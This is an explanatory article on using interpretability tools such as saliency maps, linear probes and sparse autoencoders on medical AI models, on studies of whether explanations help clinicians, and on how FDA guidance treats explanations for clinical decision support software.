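# Applying interpretability tools to medical AI

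## Medical AI models and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Its tools read the numbers inside a model while it runs, and some also change them. In medicine, people use these tools to explain a result to a doctor, to look for bias, to flag answers that are probably wrong, and occasionally to find out whether a model has learned a sign of disease that nobody had described. Most of the tools came from outside medicine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to computer vision and language processing, where by the mid-2010s researchers were already inspecting single units of image networks and training small classifiers on the numbers inside language networks.

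### The models and where hospitals use them

An image classifier takes a scan and returns a score for each finding it was trained to recognise, such as a fracture or a tumour. Most of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized are for radiology. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from 2023 to 2025. The number of distinct products is lower, because a new version of an existing device counts as another authorization. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reported that the total had passed 1,600 by September 2026.

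Image-and-text models draft the radiologist's report. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has used generative tools this way since 2024, with physicians reviewing every draft, according to *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Language models turn recorded consultations into notes, summarise old records and draft replies to patients. At the Mayo Clinic, a tool named Record Time sorts and summarises the files that patients bring from other hospitals. One physician there told Duffy (*One of the world's most prominent hospitals*) that it saves him five to 30 minutes of preparation per visit. Patients also ask general chatbots medical questions directly.

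Models trained on genomes treat DNA as a long string of letters and learn to predict missing letters. Researchers use them for tasks such as judging whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. So far, the models are mostly research tools. The closest example in BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* is a much narrower kind of model, a blood test authorized in 2025 that measures the activity of immune-response genes in patients with suspected sepsis.

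Estimates of how common these tools are depend on what is counted. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic record system in 2024, mostly risk scores for outcomes such as readmission. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of hospitals on the Epic record system had adopted a note-taking tool by June 2025. Epic hospitals were 42.4% of the sample, so those with such a tool make up only about a quarter of it, and the figure does not cover hospitals on other record systems. The newest hospital figures come from a small commercial survey of 120 US health systems, Eliciting Insights' *Health Systems Accelerate AI Adoption, with 67% Increase in Multi-Solution Deployment* (2026), which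 puts adoption at 68% for note-taking and 36% for drafting replies to patients. Reported use is higher among doctors. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of respondents said they used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries.

### Layers and activations

All of these models are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the new list on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every patient. The activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from patient to patient.

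A medical image model might receive a chest X-ray and report fluid around the lung, which doctors call a pleural effusion. On an upright X-ray, the fluid pools at the bottom and fills in the sharp corner between the ribs and diaphragm. The model's first layer receives the pixels, and its last layer produces a score for fluid. Early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and deeper ones to more complicated patterns, as Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 (recounted by Barez and colleagues). Somewhere in the middle, the model represents the X-ray as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. A language model works in much the same way, except that every word or fragment of a word has its own list at every layer.

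A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so it usually doesn't stand for one concept, such as fluid. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute this to the limited number of units that a network has for all the properties it must encode. A concept such as heart failure is also spread over many units, as Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain for medical language models in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Most interpretability tools either work around these problems or ignore them.

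### The tools, tried on one X-ray

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of the film that some method scores as important to the output. One way to get the scores is to grey out a patch, run the model again and record how far the fluid score falls. Another is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. If the bottom corner of the lung lights up, that is only partly reassuring, because a heatmap doesn't show what the model detected there. The same corner would light up if the model had responded to a collapsed lobe or a raised diaphragm. Metzger and colleagues add that such methods offer no way to change how the model reaches its decisions.

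A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, to test whether they carry a given piece of information. For the X-ray model one would run a few thousand films through it, save the activations $x$ from one layer, and fit a weight for each number so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes close to 1 when a radiologist saw fluid and close to 0 otherwise. Here $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test is accuracy on films the probe has not met. Researchers keep the probe simple on purpose: a powerful classifier could work out the answer for itself from raw ingredients, and its success would then say little about the layer. A probe also has to know its target in advance. Somebody must have thought of fluid, and labelled the films for it.

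The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without that. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each list of activations as a few active features out of thousands. A feature (papers also say "latent") ideally stands for one concept. In the standard form, with $x$ again the activations from one layer and not the X-ray itself, the two halves of the network are

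$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned baseline $b_d$, which is roughly what a typical film's activations look like. Each row of $W_e$ is a pattern, and multiplying by it measures how strongly that pattern is present in what remains. The bias $b_e$ sets a separate threshold for each feature, and ReLU turns everything below the threshold into zero. The output $z$ is far longer than $x$ (16,000 entries for a thousand activations would not be unusual), and nearly all of its entries are zero.

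The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the activations. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by its direction, sums the results, and adds back the baseline to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If only features 88 and 3,107 are active, at strengths 1.2 and 3, then $\hat{x}$ is the baseline plus 1.2 times feature 88's direction plus 3 times feature 3,107's direction.

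The loss has two terms that work against each other. The first is the squared reconstruction error, which grows as the autoencoder loses information. The second is a penalty that adds up the strengths of all the active features, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. Without the penalty, the network could use all 16,000 features on every film, and none would need to mean anything. The network could still keep the penalty small by making $z$ tiny and $W_d$ huge, so implementations usually hold the columns of $W_d$ to a fixed length. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be strongly active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several newer designs that avoid this shrinkage, including TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each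 input.

People name a feature afterwards, typically by looking at the films on which it is most active. Suppose the twenty films on which feature 3,107 is most active all show fluid. By the grading that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, this is weak evidence that the feature represents fluid, since whoever picked the label saw only examples that suit it. Better evidence would come from unseen films, especially difficult near misses such as collapsed lobes and raised diaphragms with no fluid. An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because a more specialised feature, such as one for fluid on the left only, may respond to some of those cases instead.

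With heatmaps, probes and autoencoders the researcher only watches. Ablation and steering interfere.

Ablation means setting a feature or component to zero to see what depends on it. To ablate feature 3,107 one stops the model at the chosen layer, takes that feature's contribution out, and lets the remaining layers run on the result:

$$x' = x - z_{3107}\, d_{3107}$$

where $d_{3107}$ is its column of $W_d$. If the fluid score collapses, the later layers needed that contribution. The obvious alternative is to hand the model the autoencoder's reconstruction with the feature missing, and it is a mistake. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the model would lose the feature and everything the autoencoder had failed to capture, and one could not tell which loss did the damage.

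Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, uses a simple version. It averages the activations of positive examples and of negative examples at one late layer, and uses the two averages to define a direction $d$. It then runs the model on new examples, adds $\alpha d$ to the activations at that layer, and lets the run continue with no other changes. For the X-ray model, $d$ would point from films without fluid towards films with it, and $\alpha$ would set the size of the change.

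A concept bottleneck model is built to show what its answers are based on, so it needs no separate interpretability tool. It first scores named concepts, which on a chest X-ray might include a filled-in corner between the ribs and diaphragm, a curved upper edge to the shadow, and a heart pushed to one side. It then derives its answer from those scores alone. A radiologist who disagrees with the score for the corner can overwrite it and see how the answer changes. The drawback is that someone must choose and label the concepts before training, and the model is not supposed to use anything outside that list.

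### Present, used, correctable

People who apply these tools may claim that information is present in the activations, that the model uses this information to produce its output, or that changing it improves the output. These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse.

An accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. An X-ray network trained to detect fluid will very likely carry information about heart size, since the heart is in every picture, and a probe could read it even if heart size had no effect on the fluid score. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe on a toy task could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but deleting that information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Probes can also miss activations that affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*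 (2025), which looks at image models that count objects, swapping some activations changed the answer even though a probe found little in them.

Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, and the result still needs careful interpretation. A network may have two routes to the same answer, in which case ablating one leaves the output unchanged and makes a feature the model was using look unused. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing Makelov and others, describe a subtler problem. An edit can change the answer by activating a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and the researcher then wrongly concludes that the model normally uses that route.

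Whether the information is correctable is a further question. The X-ray model might, for example, rely on the mark that a hospital's portable scanner prints in the corner of the film. The mark would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical bearing on it. Portable scanners are used for patients too ill to leave their beds, and those patients have fluid more often. If ablating the feature for the mark changes the scores, the model uses it. But the ablation could easily make the model less accurate at that hospital, because the mark does predict fluid there. Checking whether an edit improves the model requires counting errors before and after, including new errors on films the model used to get right.

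### Counting errors

Suppose the model reads 1,000 films, of which 100 show fluid.

| | Model reports fluid | Model reports no fluid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No fluid | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Even at these rates, only 80 of the 170 patients the model flags have fluid, because there are so many more healthy films that a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

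Both figures depend on the threshold for reporting fluid, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen case with the condition above a randomly chosen case without it. The films above form 90,000 pairs of one film with fluid and one without, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the film with fluid scores higher in 81,000 of them. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

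*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap of 53 percentage points between a probe's AUROC for medical hazards (98.2%) and the share of hazards that the model's own written answers caught (45.1%). There is almost certainly a large gap, but the subtraction is odd because 45.1% is a sensitivity, and the probe has no sensitivity until someone picks a threshold.

It matters even more for steering. Pushing every film towards "fluid" might let the model catch 92 of the 100 cases while raising false alarms from 90 to 270. Sensitivity would rise to 92% and specificity would drop to 70%, but a paper that reported only sensitivity could call this a correction. If the push raises all the scores by about the same amount, the ranking of the films and the AUROC don't change, and the hospital could have got the same result by lowering the threshold.

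### What limits the choice of tool

Many interpretability tools can be used to study a medical model, but regulation, access to data and weights, and the consequences of error narrow the choice in practice.

Making a heatmap by greying out patches of an image requires only permission to run the model many times. Probes, autoencoders, ablation and steering all require access to the model's activations, which usually means it must have open weights, parameters that outsiders can download. Many medical products do not provide this access, and sometimes their own makers do not have it. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices notes that many are built on another company's model, with limited transparency about its training data or architecture. Probes and concept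 bottlenecks also need labelled patient records, which hospitals cannot freely share.

Regulation affects what a manufacturer must explain and to whom. The American rules for generative devices are still unsettled, and the discussion paper does not commit the agency to anything.

A missed effusion can leave a patient short of breath and untreated, and a falsely reported one can lead to a needle in the chest. A wrong but persuasive explanation could cause either harm. There is little outside evidence to catch such mistakes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of those devices, and only three had studies that looked at outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Metzger and colleagues, who favor using sparse autoencoders in medicine, advise against relying on interpretability to make up for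 this lack of evidence. They class sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact, which cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

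## Deciding who needs the explanation and whether it helps them

Before choosing a tool, someone has to decide who will read its output and what that person will do with it. A hospital's sepsis alert is a good test case. Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure. Hospitals want to catch it early, but its symptoms are vague. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, the alert they built at Duke University's hospital system. A neural network uses the records of patients in the emergency department to score their risk. A nurse checks the scores on an iPad and phones the doctor responsible for any high-risk patient, and the doctor decides whether to treat.

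In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar sort the people who might want a model explained into developers, medical researchers, regulators, clinicians and patients. They match each group's questions to kinds of explanation, such as importance scores for the inputs, similar past patients, and counterfactuals, which show what change in the inputs would have produced a different answer. Medical researchers may study a model that no hospital will use, so the alert mainly concerns the other four groups.

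### What each reader has to decide

A developer decides whether to release an alert, retrain it or drop some of its inputs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that an alert that updates every patient's risk every 20 minutes may be picking up the doctors' own suspicions. It could do this by relying on, for example, orders for blood cultures, which doctors place once they already suspect an infection. Such an alert would do well on past records but give doctors little new information. To catch this fault, the developer could use a ranking of the inputs across thousands of patients, perhaps with an ablation to check that the network depends on the orders. The developer can then remove the orders from the inputs, retrain the network and test it again.

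Explaining the model won't expose every fault. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians saw cases based on eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. An alert trained to predict that formal onset could base every score on sensible evidence and still prompt treatment late. The mistake is in the choice of label, and a developer can find it by asking what the alert is for.

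A regulator decides whether hospitals may use the alert, and with what restrictions. Whatever the law requires, this decision concerns the whole patient population, so the regulator needs to know which inputs drive the scores, whether that fits medical knowledge, and whether some groups get worse predictions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, therefore pairs policymakers and auditors with summaries of the whole system. The reasons behind one patient's score are useful to a regulator mainly as a spot check. Some bodies also want a particular kind of model. Imrie and colleagues give the example of the American Joint Committee on Cancer, which requires risk models to be explicit equations.

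The doctor in the emergency department decides whether to treat this patient now. At Duke, the doctor learns the patient's risk category over the phone, and any explanation has to fit into that call. Two or three facts that the doctor can check at the bedside might fit, but a chart of forty importance scores would not. Imrie and colleagues also suggest showing similar past patients. A doctor who thinks those patients are nothing like this one would then have a reason to doubt the score.

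Sendak and colleagues gave interpretability a low priority and relied on thorough documentation and on validation at their own hospital. They point out that doctors act on laboratory tests every day without knowing how the tests work, because they know the tests' sensitivity and specificity and because regulators make sure the tests are reliable. Sepsis also has no universally accepted definition, and nobody fully understands how it develops, so it is hard to say what a correct explanation of the sepsis score would look like.

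According to Imrie and colleagues, patients mostly want to know why they got a prediction and what they could change. This works for a heart disease score, since a patient can stop smoking, but it works poorly for sepsis, because patients can't lower their heart rate at will. The patient or family can still ask for a second opinion or object to being sent home. To do that, they need the doctor to tell them in ordinary words that software contributed to the decision, how often the software is wrong, and why the doctor agreed or disagreed with it. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

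### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations of single predictions offer "false hope" and that testing the whole system should come first. They cautioned against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. According to Imrie and colleagues, the argument is based on an "interpretability gap" that arises partly from the explanation method and partly from how people interpret its output.

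Suppose the sepsis alert lists a fast heart rate and low blood pressure as the main reasons for a high score. The list may be wrong, since these methods only approximate what a model does, and different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Even a correct list shows only that the two inputs affected the score. The doctor infers that the patient is going into shock and that the model has detected it, but the network may have combined the two numbers in a way no doctor would accept. The list is likely to make the doctor more confident either way.

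Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2021. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because the rationale sheds little light on the model but leaves people thinking they understand it. *To explain or not to explain?* describes a further risk, that clinicians mistake an input that merely predicts the outcome for one that causes it. Language models can also write their own explanations, and the diabetes review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026) warns that these can be fluent without reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

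The other half of the argument is about what should justify using a model. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to aspirin and statins, which doctors used because clinical trials showed that they helped, without understanding how. The comparison is fair, but trial results carry over from one hospital to another less reliably for an alert than for a tablet, because an alert depends on how local staff keep records and which patients the hospital treats. That is a reason for more testing, specifically local testing like Duke's. But Lunde found that even ordinary trials of patient outcomes are rare.

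### Replies to it

Imrie and colleagues accept the warning about individual predictions but think explanations still have much to offer. They quote Ghassemi and colleagues as conceding that explanations can be "extremely useful" when applied to how an AI process works overall. So there is little disagreement about whether explanations help developers or regulators, and the dispute is mostly about whether they help at the bedside.

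The best argument for explanations is that they find faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research hub CHAI, shows a brain-scan classifier that correctly reported a tumour while relying on the patient's eyeball. The classifier would have passed a test on similar scans. This flaw is common enough in brain imaging that developers now often remove eyes and skulls from the scans before training. Ghassemi and colleagues distrust explanations of single predictions like this one, but it helped because its reader was looking for faults in the model and could change it. A doctor looking at one image explaining one patient's result has neither the time to look for such faults nor the means to fix them.

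Others want explanations so that doctors and patients can contest a decision. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that several authors think the need for explanation grows with the stakes, because more far-reaching decisions need more justification. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* summarises Bjerring and Busch's argument that a clinician who cannot understand a recommendation cannot pass its reasons on, so the patient cannot give informed consent. This supports a fairly modest kind of explanation. If the alert went off because someone typed the wrong temperature or filed another patient's blood result in the record, the doctor needs to see which data it used. A list of the patient's recorded values would show that without claiming to show how the network weighed them.

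People who agree that context matters disagree about whether a shortage of medical experts makes explanations more or less necessary. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations are critical in poorer countries, where doctors often lack the tests and specialists that could confirm an AI's answer. According to the systematic review, Kempt and colleagues think that better access to care in places with few experts may justify a lower standard of explanation. Which view is right depends largely on whether explanations help doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones, which researchers can test.

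Explanations are easier to justify for people who want to learn from a model. Imrie and colleagues give the example of liquid biopsy, a blood test for cancer. Early sequencing studies screen many candidate markers, but a practical device can measure only a few. Researchers have used explanation methods to choose those few. A misleading explanation does relatively little harm here, because someone will test the marker before any patient depends on it.

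### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed a series of cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each explanation was a heatmap over the chest X-ray.

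Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The university's own account, Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, reports these changes from a baseline accuracy of about 73%:

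| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |

The heatmaps did not help clinicians overcome the biased model's influence, even though they marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. This is strong evidence against using heatmaps at the bedside, but it counts less clearly against other kinds of explanation. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, work out that bone density indicates a patient's age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of disease. A written explanation such as "this score depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better.

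The extra 1.5 points that the heatmap added to the accurate model also need careful interpretation, because accuracy can rise simply because clinicians agree with the AI more often. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses. Clinicians agree with it in 85% of the cases where it is right and in 40% of the 20 where it is wrong, so they get 68 + 12 = 80 cases right. An explanation that contains no information but makes them agree five percentage points more often would raise this to 72 + 11 = 83, even though they would catch only 11 of the AI's mistakes instead of 12.

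For this reason, an experiment that includes only correct advice can't show that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the diagnostic advice was right in every case, so anything that made participants more likely to follow it would have made them more accurate. According to Imrie and colleagues, 10 of 13 physicians in a tuberculosis study they cite read chest X-rays more accurately with explainable AI than without it, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer.

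One experiment separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In this study, reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first unaided, then with the AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The same review describes a trial with 118 participants in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, those participants were not experts, and people can like an explanation without it changing their decisions.

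A study of sepsis care directly supports that last point. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, the doses that colleagues had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with importance scores for the inputs. The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with scores shifted it by 85 ml an hour. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Some complained that the scored inputs did not seem physiologically plausible.

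The experiment measured influence because sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer. It isn't clear that a hospital should want more of that influence. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescriptions after seeing an AI's advice in 105 of 228 trials, and some of that advice was deliberately unsafe.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also measured the quality of treatment decisions. Five sepsis experts first scored every possible treatment for six difficult cases. The researchers then randomised 228 US critical care physicians to receive a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Every physician also handled one case without AI. The experiment varied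 the form of the advice and did not test explanations, but it is relevant to the popular idea that explanations protect doctors from bad advice by giving them more to reason about.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

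No form of advice did statistically significantly better than leaving physicians unaided, although a single recommendation did significantly better than advice listing options to avoid. Physicians given a poor recommendation often still chose a good treatment, frequently one step away from what was recommended, such as a little less fluid. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. Several physicians who saw multiple options found them confusing. A recommendation alone can apparently prompt a doctor to reconsider, and reading extra material takes some of the attention needed for that.

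The same paper shows a risk in testing the system but skipping the explanation. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' choices, but this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. Someone who looked only at the average over all patients would have approved the alert for the cases in which doctors most want help.

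Clinicians saw heatmaps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues and in the neurosurgeon study, and input scores in the study by Nagendran and colleagues. None of the three studies included probe outputs or sparse autoencoder features, so the results apply to those tools only by analogy. A feature labelled "advanced age" would probably be easier to understand than a highlighted area over the ribs on a heatmap. But someone chose that label after looking at examples, and a doctor at the bedside can't check it.

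### Writing down the purpose and the test

Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gave a 2025 talk titled *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?* He considered it unclear how far the newer methods for looking inside models offer insights that people can act on in realistic medical tasks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad and colleagues, including Wallace, proposes a checklist for researchers: define a goal, identify the audience, propose a concrete action, try it, use realistic settings, and judge success by practical results. The steps below adapt that checklist to a hospital thinking of adding explanations to its sepsis alert.

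1. **Name one reader and one decision.** The emergency doctor who takes the nurse's call decides whether to start antibiotics now or to examine the patient again in an hour. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, opens its list of questions about any AI tool by asking what decision it changes. A tool with no action attached, it warns, is rarely ready for practice.

2. **Write down what the reader should do differently.** "Reject more of the false alerts" is something a hospital can measure. "Trust the alert more" is a benefit only when the alert is right.

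3. **Choose the rival.** Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. For the doctor, the obvious rivals are the alert alone and the alert with its local false-alarm rate. For a developer who wants to change a language model's behaviour they are a better prompt or further training, which often beat interpretability methods in AxBench, a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite.

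4. **Set the pass mark before seeing any results.** The test cases must include wrong alerts, and the hospital should count right and wrong ones separately. With 60 justified alerts and 40 false ones, the pass mark might be eight more false alerts rejected and at most one more justified alert missed.

5. **Add a group that gets scrambled explanations.** *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used this design in ten cases. The researchers shuffled which contribution score belonged to which input and did not tell the doctors. If scrambled explanations work as well as real ones, the doctors are not using the content.

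6. **Check that the explanation is stable.** Retraining the model with a different random seed, or changing a patient's record slightly, should not produce a different set of reasons. Orgad and colleagues note that explanations which vary like this undermine trust, especially where people base interventions on them.

7. **Choose the method last.** By now the earlier answers rule out a good deal. A developer who suspects that the alert relies on orders for blood cultures has a use for a probe and an ablation. The doctor on the phone needs a couple of facts about the patient, and if the local false-alarm rate helps just as much, the hospital can leave the explanation out.

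## What regulators require of an explanation

Rules on medical software call for transparency about the system and for explanations of individual outputs. Transparency about the system covers its purpose, the data used to train and test it, and how often it is wrong and for which patients. A manufacturer can write all of that from its own test records without looking inside the model. An explanation of a single output covers, for example, why the model gave a patient's X-ray a high score for fluid, and producing it may require an interpretability tool. American and European rules call mostly for transparency about the system. Where they do call for an explanation of a single output, it should be one that a doctor or patient can understand, and none of the rules below requires a manufacturer to derive it from the model's activations.

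### When software counts as a device in the United States

Software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under American law, and the manufacturer usually needs the FDA's authorization to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
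- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is final but not binding, so a manufacturer may satisfy the statute in another way. It gives dozens of examples, three of which show how much the results of applying the criteria can differ. Where an example does not mention a criterion, the FDA assumes the software meets it.

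| Criterion | Software that marks disease on an image | Sepsis alert | Tool suggesting follow-up after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails | Met | Met |
| Uses medical information | Fails | Met | Met |
| Recommends, does not direct | Fails | Fails | Met |
| Clinician can review the basis | Met | Fails | Fails |

The chest X-ray model is therefore a device however well its manufacturer explains it. So is software that interprets a heart tracing or DNA, because the FDA counts a genetic sequence, and even a list of a patient's variants, as a pattern. A stream of readings from a glucose monitor is also a pattern, although a single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. A better explanation can make software exempt only if the software works on records and text. A tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary can be exempt, but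 it becomes a device if it analyses the image itself. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption.

The FDA loosened the criterion on recommendations in January 2026. It still regards a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction as a directive, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) ties the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The agency did not ask for public comment first, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

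Software can also count as a medical device because it supports urgent decisions. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts can stay outside device regulation, but the same tool cannot if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Doctors responding to a sepsis alert have this problem. The FDA regulates the alert as a device because no explanation could make up for the missing time.

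### What the clinician must be able to review

The mammogram tool fails only the requirement for independent review, so it best shows what the FDA expects from an explanation. In the example, the developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label states its purpose, users and patient population, and the doctor has enough time to think. The FDA still finds three things missing. The doctor cannot tell which information the tool took from the record or the radiologist's report. The label does not detail how independent the development and validation data were, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. Nothing identifies the key variables that influenced the recommendation for this patient.

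Only the missing key variables concern a single output, and reporting them need not involve looking inside the model. In another of the agency's examples, a tool suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and average daily steps. It passes by showing the doctor four things they can check: both inputs, a plain summary of how the tool analyses them, the patient's average beside that of similar patients, and the number of days with missing data.

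For a neural network, the FDA also recommends a plain-language description of the general method, the data and the validation results, at a level of detail that suits the user. This applies however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The guidance does not mention weights or activations. Importance scores for the inputs could help a manufacturer name the key variables. A sparse autoencoder feature would be harder to use, because the agency wants the recommendation to rest on information that the clinician could be expected to understand independently, and a feature's meaning is known only as far as someone has established it. That last point is an inference from the guidance, which does not discuss such tools.

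The guidance suggests usability testing in some cases to check whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but it sets no test of whether the variables shown on the screen drove the output. This is a weakness because importance scores are only approximate, so a manufacturer could easily list plausible variables in good faith and be wrong about them.

Software that fails the criterion is regulated as a device, so the manufacturer has to go through device review. In American law, a reviewable explanation is therefore mainly a condition for avoiding regulation. The software with the greatest potential for harm usually cannot avoid regulation even with such an explanation.

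### What follows for a device

A manufacturer can bring a device to the American market by three main routes. A 510(k) submission shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. On every route, the FDA assesses whether the device is safe and effective for its stated use, mainly from evidence about its performance.

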